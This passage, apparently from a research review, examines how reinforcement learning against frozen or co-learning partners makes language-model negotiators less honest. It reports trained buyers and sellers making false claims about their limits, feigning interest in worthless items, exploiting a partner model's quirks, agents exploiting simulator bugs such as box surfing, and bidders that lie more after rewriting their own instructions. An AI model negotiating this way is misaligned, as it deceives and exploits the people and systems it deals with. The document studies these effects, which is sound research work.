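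These results support the objection for listeners that start without a language and learn alongside the speaker. The symbols never acquired a meaning, so neither network could have lied with them. A listener that is a language model has already been trained on human text, where "I can't go higher" has a meaning and people often believe it. If the listener's weights are frozen, it also can't learn to discount the claim, however often the policy repeats it.

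Language models don't behave like the theory's senders either. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in the sender's role, told them the true number, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. The models mostly stated the true number plus the bias rather than giving vague messages. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

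This exaggeration gained the models nothing, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to their messages, and it learned to subtract the bias. A receiver that took the number at face value would have given each sender exactly the pick it wanted. The models could also have done better. After the researchers told them how many intervals the best equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. Training on payoff might bring out this kind of ability where a prompt about payoffs does not.

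Real listeners fall between the two extremes. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* cites evidence that receivers often trust messages too much even when they know the sender's incentives. In the tournaments of *Verification Required* (2026), one sender model did well in a small setting by fabricating and exaggerating aggressively. The same strategy did worse in a larger setting, where receivers detected and penalized fabrication more often. In terms of the condition above, the sender's lies became less believable and carried a larger expected penalty.

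### Deals that no bargaining rules can save

When both sides misstate their limits, some worthwhile deals fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under broad conditions no bargaining rules can ensure that every worthwhile deal goes through.

Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and a single object. Each party knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as a random draw from a known range. The two ranges overlap, so a deal is not always worthwhile. Either party may stay out if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no bargaining rules lead rational parties to trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

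The proof uses the revelation principle to cover every possible kind of haggling. For any bargaining game and the best strategies for playing it, a broker could ask both parties for their limits in private and then play those strategies for them, with the same results. If a party could gain by lying to this broker, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so its strategy there wasn't the best one. The proof therefore only needs to consider brokers to whom honesty is each party's best reply.

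But to get honest reports, the broker must leave a buyer with a high limit at least as much profit as the buyer could get by claiming a lower one, and leave a seller with a low cost at least as much as the seller could get by claiming a higher one. When the ranges overlap and every worthwhile trade goes ahead, these profits add up to more than the surplus. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shortfall averages 1/6, which happens to equal the average surplus.

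Myerson and Satterthwaite illustrate the loss with a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. If the seller's cost c and the buyer's limit v are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller does best to ask for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer to bid 2v/3 + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.3 therefore asks for 0.45, and a buyer with a limit of 0.5 bids about 0.42. They fail to trade, although any price between 0.3 and 0.5 would have suited both.

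Trade happens only if the two values differ by at least a quarter. About 44% of the worthwhile deals are lost, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still capture about 84% of the possible gains on average. No other set of rules does better in this example. The parties exchange no messages in this game, so they misstate their values only through their offers.

### Feigned interest and drifting language

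In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) gave an early report of learned deception in negotiation. They collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls that each person valued differently. They trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations, then used reinforcement learning to raise its own score. Some versions also planned ahead by generating ten replies, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the reply with the best average result.

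Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which their models showed interest in an item worth nothing to them and later conceded it as if making a compromise. In their example, the two hats are worth 5 points each to the model, and the four books and the ball are worth nothing. The model first offers to give up the ball if it can have everything else. When the human partner refuses, it asks for only the hats and scores the maximum of 10.

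The example is weaker evidence of deception than the description suggests. The model asks for the books but never says that it values them, and its later statement that it needs the hats is true. Lewis and colleagues also don't report how often the model trained only to imitate people used the same tactic. The example comes from a version that was both trained on reward and planned ahead, so the planning may have contributed as much as the training. Their explanation is still plausible. People in the data were generally honest, so an imitating model rarely writes a deceptive line, while a search for high scores will select one if it works in simulation.

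For the same models, the risk of losing a deal depended on the partner. The version that combined training with planning reached agreement in 94.4% of games against the imitation model, but in only 57.2% of games against people. Many people preferred getting no points to giving in. In completed deals with people, this version averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model. When failed deals are counted as zero, the averages are 4.6 and 4.7. Harder bargaining gained nothing with people, although it had looked very profitable against the imitation model.

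This version also annoyed its human partners by beginning messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate these phrases with the partner accepting whatever followed, because the phrases usually came near the end of the human conversations.

During reinforcement learning, Lewis and colleagues updated only one of the two networks and kept the other as a fixed copy of the imitation model, because updating both had led them away from human language. The score depends on how the goods are divided, and the networks can agree on a division in a private code as well as in English. A fixed partner trained on human conversations responds sensibly only to messages that resemble them. To limit this drift further, Lewis and colleagues returned to imitation training after every four reinforcement updates. The KL penalty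 in later work serves a similar purpose.

Keeping the partner fixed also affects honesty. A sentence can be a lie only if speaker and listener share its meaning. In the 2017 set-up, fixing the partner preserved that shared meaning by keeping the conversation in English. But it also meant that the partner never learned to discount the sentences that training made more common, so it remained as easy to mislead as it had been at the start.

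### Haggling over groceries

The most direct test of the argument is an experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. A buyer and a seller haggle over ten cheap groceries for up to six rounds. In each round, both send a message and an offer at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint once the buyer's offer reaches the seller's. There are four conditions, in which both parties know the other's limit, only the seller does, only the buyer does, or neither does. Each model played 320 negotiations, eight per product in each condition.

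Five untrained models played against copies of themselves and made deals in at least 97.5% of sales in every condition. The table covers the sales in which one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own. The judge rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without misleading. A failed deal counts as a share of zero.

| Model | Informed seller's honesty | Informed seller's share of surplus | Informed buyer's honesty | Informed buyer's share of surplus |
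|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 0.28 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 1.16 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 0.41 | 1.26 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 0.35 |

Bargaining theory predicts that the informed party will take most of the surplus. Here it never got half of it, although it misled a partner that the judge rated as slightly too trusting. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed party opened with an ambitious offer and the informed party made concessions toward it. An offer contains no claim for the other party to doubt, as it might doubt a statement about costs.

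The table does not show what honesty would have earned, because no condition required the informed party to tell the truth. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also plot each model's honesty against its average profit and find that profits differ by no more than 0.01. That comparison is not very informative, since a model playing against itself averages about half the surplus whenever it makes a deal, honestly or not. *Evolving Deception* (2026) offers a better comparison, between bidding agents with and without explicit permission to deceive. The agents already deceived by default, and permission made them deceive more without improving their win rates. GPT-5, for example, rose from 0.64 to 0.78 on the study's measure of deception density. Models thus produce many misstatements before they are trained to negotiate, and reinforcement learning could reinforce the ones that improve results, even if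 those are few.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained the smaller Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They used GRPO, whose clipping rule can drop some words from the update, and CISPO, a variant that keeps every word in it. The buyer and seller were trained in separate runs, each against a frozen, untrained partner. The side in training knew both limits, while its partner knew only its own. The table gives the changes from the untrained model under the same information conditions. Price shifts and profits are fractions of the surplus, and the price shifts cover completed deals only.

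| Side in training | Method | Price shift toward that side | Change in its profit | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | 0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | 0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

All four runs fit the prediction that training on price makes a negotiator more successful and less honest. The CISPO seller also shows that going too far can limit profit. It raised prices the most and its honesty fell the most, but its profit grew less than the GRPO seller's. Its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller.

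Some of the CISPO seller's gain came from mistakes by the frozen buyer. The average price in its completed deals was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to refuse and buy on the open market. Liu and colleagues prevent their seller from making the equivalent mistake, but the buyer had no such safeguard.

The seller also became less honest in sales where dishonesty did not raise its profit. It had not trained on sales in which neither side knew the other's limit, but in those sales its honesty fell by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO, and its profit fell by 0.10 and 0.28. The condition at the start of this section can explain why a policy learns a tactic during training, but the policy may still use that tactic in other settings where it is unprofitable.

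In a further set of runs, one policy learned both roles by playing against itself. It pushed prices up as a seller more strongly than it pushed them down as a buyer, so it did not settle on an even split, and prices rose in most conditions. Where neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO.

These policies also closed fewer deals than the untrained model. Every deal in this game realizes the whole surplus, so a fall in total welfare means fewer deals. In the sales where only one side knew both limits, total welfare fell by between 0.04 and 0.14 of the surplus when the trained policy sold or played both roles. For example, it fell from 0.90 to 0.83 when a policy trained with CISPO played both roles and the buyer knew both limits.

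The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not explain those losses, because it requires the buyer's and seller's ranges to overlap. The game has almost the same rules as Myerson and Satterthwaite's split-the-difference example, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues chose ranges that never overlap. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit always lies between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars and the buyer's between 2.10 and 3.00. A posted price of 2.10 would therefore suit both sides in every sale. It would also remove any reason to lie, because neither side could change the price by what they said. The lost deals therefore result from what the policies learned to do, and private information did not make them unavoidable.

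### Bland words, harder offers

In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' example of a salt sale, training changed the models' offers, but their messages stayed bland. If false claims move prices, training should change the messages too. The seller raised its price. The buyer opened by offering its entire limit of 6.17 dollars before training and 5.50 afterwards. The trained pair closed at 6.50, which was more than the salt was worth to the buyer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in the offers and not in the language.

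That conclusion complicates their honesty result, because the judge model reads the offers along with the messages. If it gives sellers lower honesty scores for asking high prices, as it may have done with the salt, some of the measured fall in honesty reflects hard bargaining rather than dishonesty.

The frozen partners' scores add to this doubt, because they changed even though the partners' weights did not. The frozen buyer's honesty score rose against the CISPO seller, by 0.16 when the buyer knew both limits and by 0.20 when neither side did. The frozen seller's honesty score fell by about 0.1 against the trained buyers in some conditions. A frozen model may write differently to a tougher opponent, but the judge may also be responding to how the whole sale went.

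Runs without the step that replaces rewards with ranks give another reason for caution. Without that step, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell half as much (0.18 instead of 0.36), but the price shift shrank only from 0.46 to 0.40. If false statements had produced most of the price gain, the gain should have shrunk more. With GRPO, removing the step hardly changed the fall in honesty (0.30 instead of 0.35), so the honesty effect does not depend on the ranks.

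The theory of cheap talk also predicts harder offers. The selfish networks of Cao and colleagues sent symbols that carried no information and bargained through proposals, and in the split-the-difference game both sides hide their limits without exchanging messages. A policy trained on price needs false statements only if they move its partner further than an offer would. To find out how far the words themselves became less honest, researchers could have the judge rate the messages with the offers removed.

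## Training against a partner that does not change

A frozen seller model's weights stay the same however many negotiations it plays, so it can't learn to stop falling for a trick that keeps losing it money, as a human seller eventually would. For the policy in training, the seller is in effect part of the environment. Liu and colleagues set up their Amazon bargaining game this way, with the buyer as the only agent and the seller as "a dynamic component of the environment."

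### The best response to one partner

Let J(π, σ) be the average reward that a policy π earns against a partner σ. Training with a frozen partner holds σ fixed and searches for the π that maximizes J(π, σ), which game theorists call a best response to σ. In an equilibrium, σ is also a best response to π, so neither side could gain by changing alone. A best response to a partner with bad habits exploits those habits, and it may do poorly against partners who don't share them.

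Suppose a buyer has a budget of 50 dollars and the seller's cost is 30. One frozen seller accepts a final bid of 31 dollars nine times out of ten. A deal at 31 gives the buyer 95% of the surplus, so holding out for that price earns 85.5% on average. Against a second seller that accepts 31 only three times in ten, the same tactic earns 28.5%. Both sellers would always have agreed to 40, which gives the buyer 50%. Training against only the first seller reinforces holding out, and the model never encounters a seller that usually refuses. Training reinforces false claims in the same way if the frozen partner tends to believe them.

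In practice, a policy may never find the best response to its partner, because GRPO can only reinforce behavior that appears in its rollouts. But if one of the partner's habits raises the reward often enough in those rollouts, it is likely to shape what the policy learns.

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed how much the choice of partner matters. It used the game of books, hats and balls from *Deal or No Deal?*, in which the frozen partner was a network that imitated people. About 80% of the human conversations in its training data ended in agreement, and the network agreed to very bad deals. In one example, it accepted 0 points out of 10 while the trained negotiator got 8. A negotiator that practices with such a partner rarely meets a refusal, so it has little reason to learn to compromise. When this negotiator played a copy of itself, each side averaged about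 1 point. Both kept repeating their demands until the conversation reached its limit of 20 messages, which counted as no deal.

Chawla and colleagues then trained two more negotiators with the same selfish reward but different frozen partners. One partner was the uncompromising negotiator just described. The other had learned from a reward that subtracts points for any inequality between the two sides. Each of the three selfish negotiators negotiated with about 100 people.

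| Frozen partner during training | No agreement with people | Negotiator's points | Human's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 |
| Fair-minded negotiator | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 |
| Uncompromising negotiator | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 |

Training against the uncompromising partner halved the rate of failed negotiations and left the human players better off, even though the reward did not include their outcomes. The negotiators' own points did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Chawla and colleagues suggest that this negotiator learned to compromise because it had experienced the consequences of deadlock. If so, the standard negotiator would have learned to be greedy as much from practicing with an agreeable partner as from a reward that left out the other side's outcome.

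### Four phases of a buyer's training

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer on 802 products and kept another 128 for testing. The buyer played about 31,000 games against a frozen Qwen seller over 60 updates.

Before training, the buyer usually opened close to its budget. In the cologne sale, it had a budget of 56 dollars and first offered 50. When the seller asked for 60, the buyer offered 56 and truthfully called it "my max budget." The seller accepted, so the buyer captured none of the surplus.

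Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases. During the first 12 updates, opening offers fell sharply and the buyer's share of the surplus rose. Between updates 12 and 20, the offers became so low that many negotiations ended without a deal, and the deal rate reached its lowest point. The reward stopped rising because better prices no longer made up for the lost deals. For example, a buyer that reaches a deal in 90% of negotiations and takes 40% of the surplus earns an average reward of 0.36, the same as a buyer that reaches a deal in 45% and takes 80%.

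From update 20 to 30, the buyer's opening offers rose somewhat and the deal rate recovered. The advantage calculation can explain both this rise and the earlier fall in opening offers. When most rollouts in a group end in a deal, only the cheaper purchases score above the group's average. But if most end in deadlock and score zero, even a mediocre deal scores well above average, and training reinforces the concessions that produced it.

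In the last phase, from update 30 to 60, opening offers fell again but the deal rate stayed near 90%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to increasingly skilled persuasion over several turns. On the 128 test products, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.766, compared with 0.013 for the untrained buyer and 0.402 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. The trained buyer took 84% of the surplus in completed deals, and GPT-5.4 took 44%.

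The evidence that the buyer learned to persuade is weaker than the evidence that it got better prices. Liu and colleagues cite longer conversations in the last phase as a sign that the buyer was persuading the seller to lower the price. But according to their appendix, when a worthwhile deal existed, conversations were longest around update 20 and later settled at a shorter length. The buyer may instead have learned how low this particular seller would go and how many refusals would come first.

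Their main example fits that reading. As soon as the trained buyer offered 10 dollars for the cologne, the seller named 30 as its minimum, and the sale later closed at that price. The low opening bid seems to be the main reason for the low price, since the same seller had asked for 60 when the untrained buyer opened at 50. The buyer's messages may still have helped at the end, because the seller had raised its price to 35 before it accepted 30. In its private reasoning before accepting, the seller wrote that the buyer "has capped their offer at $30," so it believed the buyer's false claim about its limit. Rerunning the test sales with the trained buyer's bids but without its messages would show how much the messages contribute.

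### What the rules of the game blocked

Liu and colleagues' software intercepts any mistaken sale below the seller's cost. Suppose a buyer with a budget of 50 paid 20 for an item that cost the seller 30. Without this safeguard, the buyer's score would be 1.5 before the scoring rule reduced it to the maximum of 1.

Even a rare mistake of this kind could have a large effect on training. Suppose that seven of the eight rollouts for a product earn 0.5 and the eighth earns 1 because the seller confused two numbers. The eighth rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If the buyer's message in the eighth rollout happened to contain a confusing mix of discounts and shipping costs, training would make such messages more likely. Over thousands of games, the buyer could learn to confuse the seller instead of learning to bargain. This tactic would not work on a competent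 seller, or on one that used ordinary accounting software.

The safeguard prevents only sales at a loss. The buyer can still exploit a seller that settles for a few dollars above cost, lowers its price in response to an extreme opening offer, or accepts a false claim about the buyer's maximum price. The last two behaviors appear in the cologne transcript.

The penalty of −1 for bidding above the budget worked quickly. The untrained buyer bid over budget in about 10% of test games. This rate fell to nearly zero within the first few updates and was 0.1% after training. When one rollout in a group of eight breaks the rule and the other seven earn similar positive rewards, the advantage of the rule-breaking rollout is about −2.65, which strongly reduces the probability of the actions taken in it.

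No comparable rule covered false statements, so a buyer that can pay 56 dollars but says it can't go above 30 keeps any gain from the claim. Liu and colleagues tracked prices, deals and budget violations but not honesty, so their results don't show how common such claims became.

### Does the skill transfer?

The score of 0.766 was measured on new products but against the same frozen seller used in training. GPT-5.4 had not practiced against that seller, so comparing the two buyers favors the trained one. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which GPT-5.4, with high reasoning effort, played the seller.

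| Buyer | Reward, Qwen seller | Deals | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.408 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | −0.274 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.182 | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 91.8% | 0.122 | 92.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 0.106 | 90.6% |

Much of the trained buyer's skill carried over from the Qwen seller to GPT-5.4. Its reward fell by almost half, but GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller for all buyers, and the other models lost an even larger share of their rewards. The trained buyer kept its lead, which suggests that it had learned more than the quirks of the Qwen seller.

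The trained buyer's deal rate fell from 92% to 75%, while the three frontier models closed about as many sales as before. Under the best-response argument, this drop is expected of a buyer that has learned one seller's breaking point and pushes others equally far. Budget discipline did transfer. Against GPT-5.4, the trained buyer never exceeded its budget, while the untrained buyer did so in 32% of games. The budget rule is the same whoever is selling, so the buyer could learn it without learning anything about the seller.

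Liu and colleagues report that the trained buyer in this test captured 0.408 of the surplus on completed deals, the same as its average reward, and the appendix repeats both values to four decimal places. By their definitions the two can't be equal, because the average reward also counts the 25% of games that ended without a deal and scored zero. Most of the other buyers' figures in this test are consistent with a share of surplus that also counts failed negotiations as zero. If the trained buyer's figure was calculated that way, its share on completed deals was about 0.54, down from 0.84 against the Qwen seller.

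Liu and colleagues also instructed the Qwen seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer. The trained buyer earned rewards of 0.695, 0.499 and 0.117 against these three personas, more than any other model. With the stubborn seller, it closed 40% of sales, while GPT-5.4 closed under 7%. The size of its lead over GPT-5.4 against the insulting seller is uncertain because the paper gives GPT-5.4's reward as 0.126 in the main text and 0.227 in the appendix. The seller is still the model used in training, so these tests change its manner more than its skill at negotiating.

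These sellers were all language models, which may share weaknesses that people lack, such as a tendency to lower their price after an extreme opening offer. Success against an unfamiliar model therefore doesn't show whether the buyer learned to bargain or learned to exploit language models in general.

### When practice makes the policy worse with others

A controlled test from customer service shows more directly how an agent can overfit to its partner. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that handle bookings, returns and similar requests by changing records in a database, while a frozen language model plays the customer. One agent trained with the customer model's sampling temperature, which controls randomness, set to 0.1, so the customer's replies varied little. Another trained with the same customer model at 1.0.

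The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards during training. In tests with GPT-4.1 as the customer, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, while its score with the original customer model stayed high. The agent with the more varied customer earned less in training but eventually did better with GPT-4.1. *LOGIGEN* infers from these curves that the first agent had learned phrasings that drew helpful replies from its customer, but gives no example.

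Customer service is an imperfect model of haggling because customers and agents mostly want the same outcome. But Tabacof and Joglekar found a similar pattern in contract negotiations, where their small seller model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, improved mainly against a buyer from the same model family as its training partners. They had trained it at ten times their standard learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Its average score with two unfamiliar buyers rose by 0.050, but its scores with the two differed by 0.175, compared with 0.032 to 0.079 for other versions of the same model.

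This seller also put fragments of its machine-readable offers into 92% of its messages, and in negotiations that failed, it repeated its demands without conceding. Its KL divergence from the starting model did not reveal these problems. The seller failed three of the four checks that Tabacof and Joglekar had set in advance, yet its divergence (0.313) was lower than that of a 31-billion-parameter seller that passed all four (0.437).

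The larger sellers improved against both unfamiliar buyers, but not always by finding better contracts. At the standard learning rate, the buyers' losses equaled 88% of the 12-billion-parameter seller's gain and 93% of the 31-billion-parameter seller's. At three times that rate, the buyers' losses were about half of the sellers' gains, and the two sides' combined benefit rose.

These sellers also changed how they opened. At the tripled rate, the 31-billion-parameter model named contract terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26% before training, although it was instructed to begin conversationally. Tabacof and Joglekar cite evidence that language-model buyers favor the first proposal they receive, so a nearly complete opening contract may exploit a weakness that many models share. They can't confirm that the openings caused the gains, and a smaller seller improved more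 while opening this way only 21% of the time.

### Choosing the partner

If a policy adapts to its partner's habits, designers can try to choose a partner with better habits. A stronger general-purpose model is not necessarily a better partner. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model built to imitate how people behave as users, including 13 behavioral patterns that ordinary chat models may not show. Across eight environments, agents trained with a frozen copy of this model outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5, and this held when each of nine other models played the user.

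*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with a model's mistakes, so a policy can learn to win their approval without completing the task. The paper proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users. The best response to such a simulator would be more useful with people, but the policy would still adapt to any errors that remained.

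A model trained against several partners has a harder time exploiting a single quirk than one trained against a single partner. In a follow-up to their Amazon experiment, Liu and colleagues made the seller the only learner and had it negotiate with several buyers through private channels. The seller had too few messages to bargain fully with all of them, so it had to find out which buyer was worth the effort. They report that its strategies also worked with negotiating styles and budget ranges absent from training. But like a single frozen partner, the buyers did not learn from their losses.

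### Softer bargaining as an unintended result

Training against a frozen partner doesn't always make a model bargain harder. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a bargaining game in which the models make binding offers through software commands and send ordinary messages separately. The seller posts a price, and the parties then have ten rounds to agree or leave.

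They first held a tournament of 15,000 negotiations, in which each of five untrained models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded quickly enough to close nearly 96% of the possible deals. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 below its own cost 11.5% of the time.

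Bergemann and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 as the frozen opponent for two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They chose a fixed opponent to keep the task stable and to prevent the degenerate play that can develop when two models learn against each other. They first trained the Qwen models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself, then trained them with GRPO. The table shows the Qwen models' results where a worthwhile deal existed, including results against o3-mini, which was not used as an opponent in training. The buyer's share covers completed deals only.

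| Stage | 8B buyer's share: GPT-4.1 | 8B buyer's share: o3-mini | 14B seller's deals: GPT-4.1 | 14B seller's deals: o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.4% | 11.2% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% | 49.3% | 41.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Imitation made the models tougher negotiators, and reinforcement learning reversed this almost exactly. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward. Its outcome term is the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal, so the model often earns something from this term by closing a deal but never by walking away.

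That explanation fits the 14-billion-parameter seller, which had been losing half of its possible deals, but not the smaller buyer. According to the reported figures, that buyer closed about 70% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 both before and after reinforcement learning, yet its share of each deal halved. Training therefore lowered the outcome term it was supposed to raise. The rest of the reward may be responsible, since up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points came from valid commands and consistent offers. Giving zero for no deal cannot by itself make a negotiator soft, because Liu and colleagues did the same and their buyer became much more aggressive.

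The two experiments also scored a policy differently when it broke its own price limit. Liu and colleagues' penalty of −1 nearly eliminated such violations. Bergemann and colleagues gave a deal at a loss the same reward as walking away, which was zero. When no worthwhile deal existed, their 8-billion-parameter seller sold to o3-mini at a loss in 4% of negotiations before training. Imitation reduced this to 0.25%, but reinforcement learning raised it to 6.5%. Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for such deals in future work.

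The trained models did not learn to exploit GPT-4.1's tendency to sell at a loss, and GPT-4.1 almost never broke its limit when facing them. The reward gave them little incentive to elicit this mistake, because a share of the surplus has no meaning in a sale with no surplus.

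## Training against a partner that is also learning

A seller that isn't being trained keeps acting on a false claim however much money it loses. A seller that is also being trained can learn to discount the claim, but training both sides creates two new problems. When one side develops a new tactic, the other has to adapt, and it may do so with another tactic that nobody planned. In some games, selfish play earns each side more whatever the other does, so two learners can end up with less than they would have earned by cooperating.

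### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of one side's tactics leading the other to develop new ones is a simulated game of hide-and-seek that involves no language. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play it in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, every hider earns +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. For the first 40% of a game, the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but they aren't directly rewarded for doing so. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

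The agents trained by self-play with PPO and went through six strategies.

| Games played (approximate) | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building |
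| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, a ramp is useless to seekers until hiders build a shelter, and hiders gain nothing by locking ramps until seekers start using them to get inside. Baker and colleagues call such a sequence an autocurriculum, because the competing agents keep setting each other new problems.

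The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders learned to lock the ramps. Riding a box, which they call box surfing, is possible because of a quirk in the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when its feet are off the ground, so if it grips the box it is standing on, the box moves too. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted that hiders would build forts but did not foresee the surfing. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies.

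The designers specified neither fort building nor box surfing, but only box surfing is an unintended strategy as this report uses the term. Baker and colleagues present the forts as a success and list the surfing among "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent. Packt Hub describes other exploits from the same project. Hiders abused the collision physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at walls with a ramp at a certain angle. When the reward included no penalty for leaving the arena, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. The final version of the game deducts 10 points from agents that go too far outside the arena. Such a penalty, like the one for bidding over budget in Liu and colleagues' bargaining game, works only for faults that the designers have noticed.

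The agents' scores did not reliably show what they had learned. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues warn that a steady reward in self-play may mean that both sides are improving or neither is. Developers who train two negotiators together face the same problem. An even split of the surplus throughout training could come from two honest parties or from two that are becoming more deceptive at the same rate.

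### What carries over to language

The experiment shows that competition and an outcome-only reward can produce unintended tactics, including some that exploit faults the designers did not know about. It is weaker evidence about how often this will happen when language models negotiate.

The hide-and-seek strategies emerged slowly and depended on the training setup. Hiders needed 25 million games to learn to build forts, while Liu and colleagues' buyer played about 31,000 games in all of its training. When Baker and colleagues varied the arena less from game to game, fewer strategies appeared, and runs with small batches never reached the fourth stage. The skills also transferred poorly. On three of five related tests, agents trained on hide-and-seek did only slightly better than agents without that training. However, the hide-and-seek agents started with no prior training. A language model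 has already been trained on many descriptions of bluffs, threats and false deadlines, so reinforcement learning only has to make some of these tactics more common.

Opponents also counter words differently from ramps. After a hider locks a ramp, the game continues with the remaining objects. A listener can counter a lie by disbelieving it, but if it disbelieves everything, messages become meaningless babble, as with Cao and colleagues' selfish networks. Two learning negotiators might therefore soon stop competing through words and continue through offers and refusals.

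Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, came closer to a test in language by training both sides of a persuasion contest. In a simplified New York, 150 "Blue" agents try to reach their destinations while 100 "Red" agents try to talk them into routes past advertising billboards. Blue agents can't tell whether advice comes from another Blue agent or a Red one. All the agents start as Qwen3-4B. After each of ten rounds, the researchers label the recorded behavior as desirable or undesirable and have a larger Qwen model generate more examples. They then fine-tune the agents with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which makes the desirable examples more likely and the undesirable ones less likely. This updates both sides' weights, though the generated examples make the training less direct than GRPO on game scores.

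The share of Blue agents that reached their destinations rose unevenly, from 46.0% before training to 57.3% in the last round. The share that visited a billboard never fell below 70.7%, its level in the eighth round. Blue agents rejected more than 90% of individual suggestions to go to a billboard, yet 84.6% of the agents that at first rejected one still ended up at a billboard. In an analysis of 1,500 journeys, 56.6% of Blue agents approached once by a Red agent visited a billboard, compared with 94.8% of those approached more than once.

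These figures probably overstate the effect of persistence. The measure counts any visit to a billboard, whether or not a Red agent caused it, and a Blue agent that is already lost has more time both to meet Red agents and to wander past billboards. It is also hard to tell how much either side learned, because both changed between rounds. Pairing the final Blue agents with the original Red ones, and the final Red agents with the original Blue ones, would separate the effects of each side's changes. The results show nothing like the clear alternation of strategy and counter-strategy in hide-and-seek.

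### Adapting without changing the weights

A model can also adapt to competition without any change to its weights. In *Evolving Deception*, language models bid against each other for a client's contract. GPT-4o plays both the client, which sees only what the bidders say about themselves, and an auditor, which compares those statements with the bidders' true abilities. After a session, a bidder reviews the transcript, including its opponent's moves, draws a lesson and rewrites its own instructions. It can rewrite them only once.

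When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, a single rewrite raised the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from 8% to 44% and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 36%. The share of their turns containing a false claim also rose, from 52% to 68% for Qwen and from 54% to 70% for Gemini. *Evolving Deception* concludes that competition favors deceptive strategies.

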